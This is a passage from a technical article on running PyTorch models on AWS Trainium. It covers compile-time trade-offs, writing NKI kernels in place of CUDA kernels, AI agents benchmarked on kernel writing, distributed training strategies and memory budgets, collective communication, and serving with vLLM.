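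Some of the other figures overstate the benefit to users because they cover only one step of the compiler's work. Scheduling instructions became up to 67 times faster for one large model, but if scheduling had taken 10% of the total time, the whole compilation would be only about 10% shorter. A change in the May release reduced one memory-planning step from 1,586 seconds to 42 on the customer model it helped most, but the average compile time across AWS's benchmarks fell by only 1.4%. One of the October changes, to how the compiler checks the order of reads and writes, reduced total compile time by about 12% across those benchmarks, which is a better guide to what an ordinary user might gain from it.

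Compiling saves time overall only if the model then runs long enough without changes. If compilation takes 30 minutes and shortens each training step from 1 second to 0.7, the developer recovers the 30 minutes after 6,000 steps, which take 70 minutes to run. A week of training would easily make up the time, but a researcher who changes the model every half hour would lose time by compiling it.

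## Custom kernels, which do not carry over from CUDA

Eager mode and `torch.compile` both begin with PyTorch operators, which Amazon's compiler can turn into code for Trainium. Many fast models also include kernels handwritten for Nvidia GPUs. TorchNeuron can't translate those, so a developer moving such a model to Trainium has to replace each one.

### Why attention has its own kernels

Attention is the best-known case. For each token in a text, the model calculates a score for every token it might relate to, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. Apart from a scaling step, one attention head needs three lines of PyTorch:

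```python
scores = q @ k.T
weights = torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1)
out = weights @ v
```

For a text of 8,192 tokens, with 128 `bfloat16` numbers per token, `q`, `k` and `v` take up 2 MiB each. `scores` has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, so it takes up 128 MiB, as does `weights`. If the chip runs the three operators separately, it writes both matrices to main memory and reads them back, moving 512 MiB in total. At Trainium3's peak speeds, moving this data takes about 110 microseconds, while the two multiplications take 51. A large model repeats this for dozens of heads in dozens of layers.

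Fusing these operators is harder than fusing an addition with `relu`. Softmax divides each weight by a total for the whole row, so the chip can't finish the first weight until it has the last score. FlashAttention, a family of GPU kernels, gets around this with a running total. Suppose a token's scores are 1, 2 and 3, and the kernel processes the first two before the third:

1. The largest score so far is 2, so the total is e^(1−2) + e^(2−2) ≈ 1.368.
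2. The third score is larger. The kernel multiplies the old total by e^(2−3), which gives 0.503, and adds e^(3−3) = 1. The new total is 1.503.

Processing all three scores together gives the same total. The kernel corrects its partial average by the same factor, so it never has to store the full matrix of scores. Traffic can fall to as little as 8 MiB, enough to read the three inputs and write the result. A compiler that only merges neighboring operators won't produce this method, because the method changes the calculation itself.

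Even with the right method, tuning a kernel takes a long time, and tuning done for Nvidia chips doesn't carry over to Trainium. *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) reports that after Nvidia released its H100 chip in 2022, attention kernels took about a year to reach 37% of the chip's theoretical peak and another year to approach 85%.

### Why CUDA and Triton kernels don't run

Nvidia's compiler turns a CUDA kernel into instructions for Nvidia chips, which Trainium can't run because it has a different instruction set. A package with a CUDA kernel usually fills only the `cuda` column of PyTorch's dispatcher table, so the operator has no code to run on a `neuron` tensor. CPU fallback helps only if the package also includes a CPU version, and many don't. Often the script fails earlier, when it imports the package, because the CPU-only build of PyTorch lacks the CUDA libraries the package needs.

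Triton is more portable than CUDA. Ringlein (2025), in slides from IBM, shows the same Triton attention kernels running on Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs in vLLM, a program for serving language models. This works because each of those chips has a compiler that accepts Triton. AWS doesn't document one for Trainium, and TorchNeuron bypasses TorchInductor, the part of PyTorch that generates Triton code. AWS describes the way developers define and register NKI kernels as "similar to Triton's", so developers who know Triton will find NKI easier to learn, but they still need to rewrite their kernels.

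For attention, the developer may not have to write a kernel. PyTorch has a standard function, `scaled_dot_product_attention`, which specifies the calculation and leaves the choice of kernel to the backend. A model that imports a GPU attention package can often switch to this function with a small edit. According to AWS's *About Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)*, the Neuron compiler automatically inserts NKI kernels for common operations, so many Trainium users already run them without knowing it. Unusual kernels, such as those for a research team's new kind of attention, are harder to carry over.

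### What a kernel author controls on Trainium

Each NeuronCore has four engines, which can work at the same time. In an attention kernel they could divide the work like this:

| Engine | General purpose | Possible job in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Matrix multiplication | Scores and weighted averages |
| Vector | Arithmetic on several inputs, sums and maxima | Largest score and running total |
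| Scalar | Functions applied to one entry at a time | Exponentials |
| GpSimd | Small general-purpose processors | Position numbers for a mask |

The core also has two fast memories. SBUF (State Buffer) holds the data the engines are working on. Its capacity per core is 28 MiB on Trainium2 and 32 MiB on Trainium3, according to AWS. PSUM (Partial Sum Buffer) has a capacity of 2 MiB and collects the results of matrix multiplications. The tensor engine must read its inputs from SBUF and write its output to PSUM, as AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI* explains. Separate transfer engines move data between SBUF and the chip's main memory.

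A single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in `bfloat16` would fill Trainium3's SBUF, so a kernel has to cut large tensors into tiles. In AWS's example, one instruction multiplies a 128-by-128 tile by a 128-by-512 tile. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices this way takes 8,192 instructions and produces 256 output tiles, each the sum of 32 products that PSUM adds up. An output tile takes up 256 KiB in 32-bit numbers, so PSUM has room for eight at a time. The kernel's programmer decides which tiles to load, in what order, and when to replace them.

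A GPU programmer works quite differently. Here is a CUDA kernel that squares every entry of a tensor:

```cpp
__global__ void square(const float* x, float* out, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) out[i] = x[i] * x[i];
}
```

The code describes the work of one thread, which squares one number. For a tensor of 128 rows and 4,096 columns, the GPU runs 524,288 threads, grouped into blocks. The hardware decides when each block runs, and switches to other threads while some wait for data. It also automatically caches recently used data, though programmers who write fast kernels manage part of the fast memory by hand.

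Trainium has no CUDA-style threads and no automatic caches. AWS says that software control makes performance more consistent and predictable. However, a poor choice of tiles can leave an engine idle, and the hardware can't compensate. Much of a heavily tuned CUDA kernel deals with how threads share data and take turns, so porting it to Trainium usually means starting again from the mathematics. Triton kernels are probably easier to port because they already work on tiles.

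### A small NKI kernel

In NKI, the kernel for squaring the same tensor looks like this:

```python
import nki
import nki.language as nl

@nki.jit
def square_kernel(x):                         # x has 128 rows
    out = nl.ndarray(x.shape, dtype=x.dtype, buffer=nl.shared_hbm)
    for i in range(x.shape[1] // 512):
        start = i * 512
        tile = nl.load(x[0:128, start:start+512])
        result = nl.multiply(tile, tile)
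        nl.store(out[0:128, start:start+512], result)
    return out
```

`@nki.jit` marks the function as a kernel for Amazon's NKI compiler. The first line of the function reserves space for the output in main memory. Each pass through the loop then does three things:

1. `nl.load` copies 512 columns from main memory into SBUF.
2. `nl.multiply` squares all 65,536 entries in the tile.
3. `nl.store` copies the result back to main memory.

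For 4,096 columns, the loop has eight passes. The compiler writes them out as eight copies of the code, so Trainium doesn't run a loop. A much larger tensor could produce too many instructions to compile, so NKI also has a kind of loop that runs on the chip.

The kernel has two weaknesses that PyTorch code wouldn't have. It handles only 128 rows, the most that one tile can have, so a tensor with more rows needs a second loop. If the tensor has 4,100 columns, the loop still makes eight passes and never fills in the last four columns.

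Compiling the ordinary expression `x * x` would probably be just as fast. A hand-written kernel is worthwhile when it can keep data in SBUF through many steps, as in attention. For more control, the programmer can use `nki.isa`, a set of lower-level functions that correspond to individual hardware instructions.

### Using the kernel in PyTorch

A PyTorch model can use the kernel once the developer has registered it as an operator:

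```python
import torch
from torch_neuronx import nki_op

@nki_op("mylib::square", mutates_args={})
def square(x: torch.Tensor) -> torch.Tensor:
    return square_kernel(x)
```

The model can now call `square(x)` in eager mode or in compiled code, where it doesn't cause a graph break. According to AWS's *Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)*, the kernel skips the first three of the Neuron compiler's four stages because its author has already made the decisions they handle. Those stages optimize the graph, plan the loops and choose the instructions. The compiler probably can't fuse neighboring operators into the kernel, so the author should include any steps just before or after it that need little computation.

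This is enough for inference, but not for training. Autograd knows the derivative of each built-in PyTorch operator, but it can't work out the derivative of a custom kernel. GPU developers have the same problem: *Custom Ops Under torch.compile*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, explains that they must tell PyTorch how to differentiate CUDA and Triton kernels too. The derivative of x² is 2x, so the backward version here is short:

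```python
def save_input(ctx, inputs, output):
    (x,) = inputs
    ctx.save_for_backward(x)

def square_backward(ctx, grad):
    (x,) = ctx.saved_tensors
    return grad * 2 * x

square.register_autograd(square_backward, setup_context=save_input)
```

During the forward pass, `save_input` keeps a copy of `x`. During the backward pass, PyTorch calls `square_backward` with the incoming gradient. If an entry of `x` is 3 and its incoming gradient is 1, the function returns 6 for that entry.

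This backward version uses ordinary PyTorch operators, which Trainium already supports. For attention, those operators would put the large matrices back in main memory, so a fast training kernel needs a second hand-written kernel for the backward pass. A team porting a model for training can expect to write about twice as many kernels as for inference.

### What Amazon supplies

AWS tells developers to check the NKI Library, its open-source collection of finished kernels, before writing their own. The library includes kernels for attention, normalization and combinations of operators that language models use. AWS's *NKI FAQ* says some of these kernels outperform what the Neuron compiler generates, but gives no measurements.

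The library is growing quickly. AWS added seven kernels in April (AWS, 2026) and another 22 in May (AWS, 2026). Three more releases from July to October, listed in AWS's release notes, brought the total to 81 new kernels in about six months. AWS calls the library "production-ready", but labeled 77 of those 81 kernels experimental. Many are for particular models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5, so the library helps teams using those models much more than teams with their own designs. The October release added a FlashAttention-2 kernel for Trainium3, but only for the forward pass.

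AWS moved NKI from beta to stable in April 2026, with version 0.3.0, but developers may still need to change their kernels as NKI is updated. By October NKI was at version 0.7.0, and AWS had told developers to replace `nl.dynamic_range`, its earlier function for loops that run on the chip. *About Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)* still teaches that function. The October release also changed the default 8-bit format in two of the library's matrix-multiplication kernels, which alters their results without raising an error.

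The NKI compiler is open source, so developers can see how it processes a kernel. The compiler produces an intermediate program, which a separate component, the Neuron compiler's back end, turns into instructions for the chip. Someone investigating a slow kernel may therefore need Neuron Explorer, Amazon's profiling tool, as well as the NKI compiler's source code.

Amazon also supplies a simulator that runs kernels on an ordinary CPU. A developer can set `NKI_SIMULATOR=1`, run an existing PyTorch script and use breakpoints inside the kernel. The simulator fills new floating-point tensors with NaN, so the four forgotten columns in the squaring example would show up immediately. On a real chip, they would contain whatever was in memory before, which might look plausible.

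AWS's *NKI CPU Simulator* warns that the simulator is experimental and can't measure speed. The simulator also doesn't check whether a kernel fits in the chip's fast memories. A kernel that needs 40 MiB of SBUF at once could pass every test on a laptop and then fail on Trainium3.

The chip's GpSimd engine remains largely closed to outside developers. AWS describes it as programmable processors for custom operations, but *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that Trainium2 and Trainium3 have no official way to add custom GpSimd code to a kernel. NKI offers only built-in instructions for this engine. Amazon's older C++ tool supports only the first Trainium and Inferentia2, and needs PyTorch/XLA. The researchers reverse-engineered Amazon's runtime and inserted their own code into compiled NEFFs, which is impractical for most companies.

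### AI agents that write Trainium kernels

Few engineers know NKI, so researchers have tested whether AI can write the kernels. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at AWS, tested language models on 150 tasks, each with a PyTorch version of the calculation. A third of the tasks were single operators, a third were fused operators, and the rest were larger parts of models, such as a whole Transformer layer. A kernel passed if it compiled and its output on random inputs closely matched PyTorch's.

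Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 6% of the tasks with one attempt and no tools. With tools for compiling and checking its code, and up to ten turns to fix mistakes, it passed 77.3% of all tasks and 74% of the hardest group. In one typical exchange, the model called a matrix-multiplication function that NKI doesn't have. The compiler's error message included the correct function name, and the model then fixed the tile shapes and the way it added up partial results.

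The tools may account for only part of the improvement, because the better result also used a revised prompt with templates for two-, three- and four-dimensional tensors. Tang and colleagues credit this prompt with most of the gain on hard tasks. They also trained a much smaller model on NKI examples. With tools, it passed 20.7% of the tasks, almost the same as the 20.0% it passed before that training.

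The main reason to write a kernel is speed, which Tang and colleagues didn't measure. Zhang and colleagues, from Stanford, AWS and the University of Toronto, did measure it. Their system, AccelOpt, starts with a working kernel and tries to make it faster. In each round, one AI agent studies measurements of the current kernels and proposes changes, and a second agent writes the new code. AccelOpt then runs the new kernels on Trainium and keeps the six best for the next round. A third agent records which changes helped. AccelOpt tries 144 new kernels per round for 16 rounds, or about 2,300 versions of each kernel.

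The benchmark has 14 kernels from real language models. Amazon's compiler generated most of the starting versions, and the researchers wrote or adapted the other four. They compared each kernel's running time with the shortest time the hardware could theoretically allow, given the data it has to move and the arithmetic it has to do:

| Chip | Average share of peak speed at the start | After AccelOpt |
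|---|---|---|
| First Trainium | 49% | 61% |
| Trainium2 | 45% | 59% |

AccelOpt achieved this with openly available models for about $223 across all 14 kernels on the first Trainium, or $16 each. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 for many separate attempts gave a similar improvement but cost about $5,800. These figures cover only language model fees and exclude the cost of running thousands of test kernels on Trainium.

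Most of the original kernels came from Amazon's compiler, so the results suggest that `torch.compile` can leave a fair amount of speed unused, at least with the compiler version of that time. They are weaker evidence of how AI compares with a good kernel engineer. AccelOpt brought one kernel, for the Mamba model design, to 54.6% of peak, slightly above the 52.7% of the best version in Amazon's tutorial. It also beat an Amazon sample kernel by a factor of 1.4, but that sample came from a collection that *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp* describes as containing "naive, unoptimized" code.

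AccelOpt made little progress on some kernels. Two were already above 80% of peak or reached that level during the search, so they had little room to improve. Another multiplied matrices with a shared dimension of 64, half of what the tensor engine is built for, and in three late rounds the agents produced no correct kernel.

In April 2026, AWS released Neuron Agentic Development, a free set of tools that help coding assistants such as Claude Code write, debug and profile NKI kernels (AWS, 2026). AWS didn't publish a success rate with the announcement.

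### How much work agents could save

Suppose a team has 20 custom kernels, and an engineer would need two weeks to rewrite each one, or 40 weeks in total. If an agent wrote 15 of them correctly, close to the pass rate in Tang and colleagues' test, and the engineer spent three days checking and tuning each of those and two weeks rewriting each of the other five, the job would take 19 weeks. The two weeks and three days are only illustrative, but either way the model fees would be small beside the salaries, and most of the remaining cost would be the engineer's time.

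A team's own kernels could be harder than the benchmark tasks. Tang and colleagues' agent began with a clear PyTorch version of each calculation, but an old CUDA kernel may have no such version, so someone would have to write one before an agent could test its work. They also compared only the kernels' outputs, so their results don't show whether an agent can write the backward versions needed for training. Random inputs can also miss rare cases, such as an attention mask that excludes every token in a row.

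Both studies used older chips and software. Tang and colleagues tested only the first Trainium, which TorchNeuron doesn't support, and used a version of the Neuron SDK from before NKI became stable. Neither study included Trainium3, and AccelOpt handled only kernels that run on a single core. AI models have improved since then, so a team starting now could well get better results.

Agents can speed up kernels for Nvidia chips too. Zhang and colleagues also ran AccelOpt on 24 Triton kernels for the H100, and made them 1.27 times as fast on average as the best existing Triton versions. Agents that make kernels easier to write also make it easier to move to Trainium, but they won't necessarily close any speed gap with Nvidia's chips.

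## Training and serving models across many chips

A large model doesn't fit on one Trainium chip, and training takes far more memory than inference. For each parameter, a common setup stores the parameter, its gradient and two running averages, which the popular optimizer Adam uses to decide how far to move the parameter. Those four 32-bit numbers take up 16 bytes. Hugging Face's *Distributed Training with optimum-neuron* likewise puts the total at about four times the size of the model. For 70 billion parameters, that is

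70 billion × 16 bytes = 1.12 terabytes,

which would take 11 Trainium2 chips to hold before the model had processed any text. Developers therefore have to divide the model among chips. PyTorch has standard tools for this, and TorchNeuron supports them on the `neuron` device.

### Four ways to divide the work

A distributed PyTorch program runs one process per device. On an Nvidia machine the device is normally a whole GPU, but on Trainium it is a NeuronCore, so a server with 16 chips runs dozens of processes.

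Distributed Data Parallel (DDP) gives every core a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. After the backward pass, the cores average their gradients and make the same update, so the copies stay identical. With 64 cores and four texts on each, the batch is 256 texts. Every core has to hold all 16 bytes per parameter, which limits DDP on Trainium2 to models of about 1.6 billion parameters, even with nothing else in memory.

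Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) also gives each core its own examples, but it divides the stored parameters, gradients and optimizer state among the cores. A training step works like this:

1. Before a layer runs, the cores exchange their pieces of it, so each one briefly holds the whole layer.
2. Each core runs the layer on its own examples, then discards the pieces it received.
3. In the backward pass, the cores collect the layer again and calculate its gradients.
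4. They add up the gradients, and each core keeps the total only for its own piece, which it then updates.

FSDP uses an idea called ZeRO. *Distributed Training of Large Language Models on AWS Trainium* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes ZeRO as an extension of data parallelism. The mildest form of ZeRO, ZeRO-1, splits only the optimizer state.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices, so several cores work on the same examples at once. The small layer from the earlier example multiplied [1, 2] by a matrix with rows [3, 1] and [−1, −2], which gives [1, −3]. Two cores can divide this in two ways:

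- **By column:** the first core has the column (3, −1) and gets 1. The second has (1, −2) and gets −3. Each core has half of the answer.
- **By row:** the first core multiplies 1 by [3, 1] and gets [3, 1]. The second multiplies 2 by [−1, −2] and gets [−2, −4]. The cores then have to add their results to get [1, −3].

Models often split one matrix by columns and the next by rows. Each core can then use its half of the first result in the second multiplication, so the cores exchange data only once, at the end. In attention, the natural split is by head, and Fu and colleagues note that the number of heads must then be divisible by the number of cores. For example, a model with 64 heads can use 32 cores but not 48.

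Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layer. With 80 layers and four stages, the first stage has layers 1 to 20 and passes its output to the second. To keep all four stages busy, PyTorch divides the batch into microbatches and feeds them through one after another. The later stages still wait at the start of each batch, and the earlier ones at the end. If every stage takes equally long, the four stages are idle 27% of the time with eight microbatches and 9% with 32.

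AWS lists support for all four, though some need more setup than others:

| Method | PyTorch interface | What the user sets for Trainium |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | DDP | The number of processes |
| Sharded data parallelism | FSDP versions 1 and 2, SimpleFSDP, HSDP | No changes for FSDP, according to AWS |
| Tensor parallelism | DTensor, DeviceMesh | How many NeuronCores share each matrix |
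| Pipeline parallelism | `torch.distributed.pipelining` | Stages, schedule and Amazon's network adapter |

Pipeline stages communicate through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), Amazon's network hardware for connecting servers. AWS says developers have to configure EFA even if all the stages are in one server.

Large training runs usually combine methods. This code arranges 64 cores in an 8-by-8 grid, with tensor parallelism along one side and FSDP along the other:

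```python
mesh = init_device_mesh("neuron", (8, 8), mesh_dim_names=("data", "tensor"))

for layer in model.layers:
    parallelize_module(layer, mesh["tensor"],
                       {"up": ColwiseParallel(), "down": RowwiseParallel()})
    fully_shard(layer, mesh=mesh["data"])
fully_shard(model, mesh=mesh["data"])
```

The GPU version would use `"cuda"` in the first line and could otherwise be the same, though the best grid may differ. Scripts for Nvidia often also contain `init_process_group("nccl")`, which names Nvidia's communication library. The CPU-only build of PyTorch that TorchNeuron uses doesn't include that library, so the call fails with an error.

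### How much memory is left

According to AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture*, software can pair a Trainium2 chip's eight NeuronCores into four logical cores, each with the combined compute and memory of its pair. A server with 16 chips then has 64 logical cores. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture* lists 1,536 GiB of chip memory for the server, which is 24 GiB (25.8 GB) per logical core.

If FSDP divides the 70-billion-parameter model evenly, each core stores 1.12 terabytes ÷ 64 = 17.5 gigabytes. That leaves 8.3 gigabytes for everything else, mainly activations, the intermediate results the backward pass needs.

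Suppose the model has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers. Activation checkpointing, which TorchNeuron supports, saves memory by keeping only some activations and recalculating the others during the backward pass. If the program keeps just the input to each layer, in 16 bits, one text of 4,096 tokens takes up

80 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 5.4 gigabytes.

FSDP also needs about 1.75 gigabytes for the 16-bit weights of the layer it has just gathered. That leaves little more than a gigabyte for the recomputed activations, the model's output and communication buffers. A sequence of 8,192 tokens wouldn't fit, because its layer inputs alone take 10.7 gigabytes.

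A single Trainium2 server can hold the model's training state, but memory would be tight during training. Four servers would reduce the stored state to 4.4 gigabytes per logical core and leave more than 21 gigabytes free. Sixteen Trainium3 chips, with 144 gigabytes each, would leave about 18.5 gigabytes free per core.

Since the October release, compilation fails if a developer's custom kernel is written for a different number of physical cores per logical core than the compiler is using. Kernels currently default to one, but AWS plans to change this to two. Developers can set `NEURON_LOGICAL_NC_CONFIG` explicitly so that an upgrade doesn't change the value unexpectedly.

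### How the cores exchange data

All four methods need cores to share data while the program runs. Most of this happens through collective operations, in which a whole group of cores takes part. If one core starts with [1, 2] and another with [3, 4], the main operations that combine or rearrange those values do this:

| Operation | First core ends with | Second core ends with | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
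| All-reduce | [4, 6] | [4, 6] | Gradients in DDP |
| Reduce-scatter | [4] | [6] | Gradients in FSDP |
| All-to-all | [1, 3] | [2, 4] | Mixture-of-experts models |

An all-gather gives every core a copy of all the pieces, which is how FSDP collects a layer. An all-reduce is a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather.

On Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch normally uses NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, for these operations. The Trainium equivalent is Neuron Collectives, which AWS's *Neuron Collectives Release Notes* (2025) describes as a set of libraries in the package `aws-neuronx-collectives`, including the plugin for EFA. PyTorch code calls the same `torch.distributed` functions on either type of chip. Each Trainium2 chip has 16 small cores that coordinate this communication.

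Connections between chips get slower with distance. Within a Trainium2 server, Amazon's NeuronLink joins 16 chips in a 4-by-4 grid whose edges wrap around, so each chip has four direct neighbors and 1,024 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. An UltraServer joins four of these servers, using NeuronLink to connect the chips in the same position in each server at 256 gigabytes a second per chip. Beyond an UltraServer, data travels over EFA at 3,200 gigabits a second per server. This is 25 gigabytes a second per chip, about a fortieth of the speed inside the server.

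Developers don't have to choose a route for the data. AWS's *About the NeuronX Runtime* says the runtime picks an algorithm automatically according to the size of the message, the arrangement of the chips and the delay the program can tolerate. Within a server, AWS gives these approximate ranges:

| Message size | Algorithm | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MB | Mesh | Cores send directly to distant chips, in very few steps |
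| 1 to 56 MB | Recursive doubling and halving | Cores exchange data in pairs, and the amount doubles or halves at each step |
| Over 56 MB | KangaRing | Data passes around a ring, with one core handling the traffic for two |

The choice greatly affects how quickly a model generates text. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, with tensor parallelism across all 64 logical cores, the server needs at least 3 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token. The cores also perform two all-reduces per layer, or 160 per token, each on only about 16 kilobytes when serving one user. A simple ring needs 126 hops for each all-reduce. At one microsecond per hop, the low end of AWS's range, communication would take 20 milliseconds per token, nearly seven times as long as reading the parameters. Mesh needs about four steps per all-reduce, so communication would take about 0.6 milliseconds per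 token if each step took as long as a ring hop.

Bandwidth limits how fast large messages can be sent, and the delay of each hop hardly matters. KangaRing suits such messages because a chip can read a piece of data once and write it to two places. AWS says this reduces memory accesses by 25% for an all-gather.

AWS says each hop between servers takes about 15 microseconds, so Neuron Collectives handle communication within and between servers separately. For an all-reduce, the cores in each server first combine their data and divide the result among themselves. Each core then exchanges only its share with the matching cores in other servers, and an all-gather inside each server completes the operation. With four servers of 64 cores each, passing data once around a single ring would take 255 hops. Using a ring at each level would take 63 hops inside the servers and three between them.

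Hybrid Sharded Data Parallel (HSDP) can reduce network traffic further by keeping a complete copy of the model in each group of cores, such as a server, and dividing it among the cores in that group. With ordinary FSDP on four servers, each server has to receive three quarters of the 70-billion-parameter model for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then exchange a similar amount of gradients. In 16 bits, that is 315 gigabytes per step, which takes about 0.8 seconds at EFA's full speed. HSDP sends only gradients between servers, which reduces this to 210 gigabytes and 0.5 seconds. But every server then has to hold the full 1.12 terabytes, which again leaves only 8.3 gigabytes free on each core. Since HSDP saves only about 0.3 seconds per step, ordinary FSDP looks like the better choice for this model on Trainium2.

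### Mixture-of-experts models and TorchTitan

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. A small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. This saves arithmetic, but the chips must still store every expert. At 16 bytes per parameter, training an MoE model with 120 billion parameters takes 1.92 terabytes of memory, more than a Trainium2 server has, even if each token uses only a twentieth of the parameters.

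Expert parallelism places different experts on different cores. An all-to-all operation sends each token to the cores that hold the experts chosen for it, and a second one brings the results back.

The amount of data varies, which is a problem for a compiler that needs fixed shapes. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and the router picks four for each of 4,096 tokens. Each expert receives 128 tokens on average, but a popular one might receive 400. An exchange with fixed sizes would have to reserve 400 places for every expert, over three times the average, or drop the excess tokens and change the model's output. In August 2026, AWS added collective operations that let each core send a different amount. In the version for hand-written kernels, AWS says the amounts can be "known only at execution time". Since October, the variable-size all-to-all has also worked across both racks of a Trainium3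 UltraServer.

For mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, TorchNeuron supports PyTorch's operations for sending tokens to experts and combining the results. It also supports `torch._grouped_mm`, which multiplies groups of tokens by different experts' matrices in one call. The underscore means that PyTorch may change the function without the usual notice. AWS describes how these operations behave under `torch.compile` in its guidance on graph breaks, so a compiled MoE model may well be split into several graphs.

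AWS lists DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 as the supported MoE families and tells developers to train them with TorchTitan Neuron. TorchTitan is the PyTorch project's framework for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. It includes a training loop, model definitions, the code that applies each kind of parallelism, and tools for checkpoints and profiling. Developers select options in a configuration file instead of writing much of the code they would otherwise need around FSDP and DTensor.

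Its maintainers report performance on up to 512 GPUs and have checked that training converges with various techniques. Those tests don't cover Trainium, which uses different kernels, a different compiler and a different communication library. A team planning a long run on Trainium should first compare a short run with the same run on a GPU.

TorchTitan also takes the place of NxD Training, Amazon's previous training library. Support for NxD Training ended with Neuron 2.32, according to AWS's *NxD Training (archived)*. AWS now includes TorchTitan in its containers for PyTorch 2.14.

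### Serving language models with vLLM

A compiled model can generate tokens, but a public service also has to receive requests, group them and manage their memory. vLLM, an open-source serving program, does this on many kinds of hardware. Amazon's vLLM Neuron plugin, which is in beta, adds support for Trainium. vLLM finds the plugin through Python's package records, much as PyTorch finds TorchNeuron, so Amazon doesn't have to maintain a separate copy of vLLM.

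This command starts a server for Llama 3.3 70B on half of a Trainium2 server:

```bash
vllm serve meta-llama/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct \
    --max-num-seqs 8 --max-model-len 4096 \
    --num-gpu-blocks-override 4096 --block-size 32 \
    --tensor-parallel-size 32
```

The server accepts requests in OpenAI's API format, so an application written for OpenAI's service can often switch to it by changing the address and the model name.

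vLLM's continuous batching keeps the chips busier. If four users need answers of 50, 100, 200 and 800 tokens, a simple server runs the batch for 800 steps, and only 36% of its places produce useful tokens. With continuous batching, a new request can take the first user's place as soon as that answer is finished. On GPUs, vLLM can also mix prompt processing and token generation in one batch. AWS's *How to use vLLM Neuron features in your deployment* says the plugin always runs them separately on Trainium. A long prompt can therefore hold up other users' answers, though the plugin limits each delay by splitting such prompts into segments. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, a 32,000-token prompt takes four passes.

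vLLM's block-by-block, or paged, key-value cache wastes very little memory. With the 32-token blocks in the command above, a 700-token conversation takes up 22 blocks and leaves four positions unused, compared with 1,348 in a static cache of 2,048. On a GPU, vLLM works out how many blocks fit in memory. On Trainium, the operator has to set the number, through an option that still has "gpu" in its name.

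The command reserves 4,096 blocks, enough for 131,072 tokens. Eight users with 4,096 tokens each need only a quarter of those blocks, so the rest can hold prefixes, the opening parts of prompts that many requests share. If a company puts the same 1,000 tokens of instructions before every question, vLLM can keep the first 992 in 31 full blocks and process only the last eight and the question for each new request. Prefix caching is on by default but works only if there are enough spare blocks.

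### The same compiler underneath

The plugin calls `torch.compile` when the server starts, and since October it has used TorchNeuron's StableHLO route by default. Users can still select the older PyTorch/XLA route with the `VLLM_NEURON_BACKEND` setting until AWS drops XLA inference.

For supported dense models (those without experts), the plugin now also does more of the work in the compiled graph, which prepares the inputs, runs the model, chooses the next token and updates the record of each request. Previously, the host prepared the inputs at every step. MoE and multimodal models still use the older method, as does speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. An operator serving a dense model therefore has to choose between the newer method and speculative decoding, and can only find out which is faster by testing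 them.

Serving through vLLM also works around TorchNeuron's lack of 8-bit floating-point types on Trainium2. The plugin can load 8-bit weights there from models prepared with Nvidia's ModelOpt tool, roughly halving the memory that the parameters need. On Trainium3, the plugin supports 4-bit weights, but only for GPT-OSS.

Large services sometimes use one group of servers to process prompts and another to generate tokens, and send the key-value cache between them. AWS says the servers in this setup need `libcuda.so.1`, Nvidia's CUDA driver library, even though they have no Nvidia chips.

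vLLM Neuron contains its own implementations of the models it supports, so a model that vLLM runs on GPUs may need new code before it runs on Trainium, despite the promise in Biran's slides of the "same model definition" across hardware. AWS's *vLLM Neuron Plugin (Beta) Documentation* has instructions for the Llama 3 family, GPT-OSS and several Qwen3 models, and a guide to adding others.

Amazon has a second plugin, vLLM Omni Neuron, for models that generate images and video, such as Wan2.2. In November 2026 it released a preview for SGLang, a serving program that competes with vLLM. The preview runs on TorchNeuron and supports some models that the vLLM instructions don't cover, including Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2.

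### What a custom server has to supply

A team whose model none of these plugins supports can write its own server around `torch.compile`. The compiler and the chip's instructions are the same, but the team then has to supply what vLLM would have added:

- a server that receives requests and returns results
- a scheduler that groups requests and pads them to the compiled sizes
- a key-value cache, if the model generates text
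- the division of the model among NeuronCores
- a warm-up step that compiles every size before the first user arrives

The scheduler is usually the hardest part of a text service. AWS's *AI Inference on Neuron*, which describes the software before the October release, says that customers who use another server for language models have to modify that server's scheduler. Those instructions rely on NxD Inference, a library that AWS will stop supporting on Trainium2 and Trainium3 in Neuron 2.34, so anyone who followed them has to move to vLLM Neuron or plain `torch.compile`.

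A model that gives one answer per input, such as an image classifier, needs much less. If it fits on one core, a small web server that collects images into fixed-size batches may be enough.

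## Which existing models and code run unchanged

A claim that a model "runs unchanged" on Trainium can mean that the code finishes without an error, that the results are correct, or that the chip does the work instead of the host's CPU. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. With CPU fallback, for instance, it can finish and give correct results while the chip is idle for much of the run. A model that runs entirely on the chip can still give wrong results if the compiler has a bug.

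### Hugging Face's table of tested models

Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. The company's Transformers library contains the PyTorch code for a large share of those models, so any model in the library might in principle run on Trainium. On 23 October 2026, Corvoysier announced a searchable table showing which ones do.

The table first shows models that Hugging Face selected from the most downloaded and top trending models on the Hub. Readers can also search the most downloaded and trending models by name. The test checks whether a model runs unmodified on Trainium, and the table includes the script, so anyone who rents a Trainium server can repeat the test.

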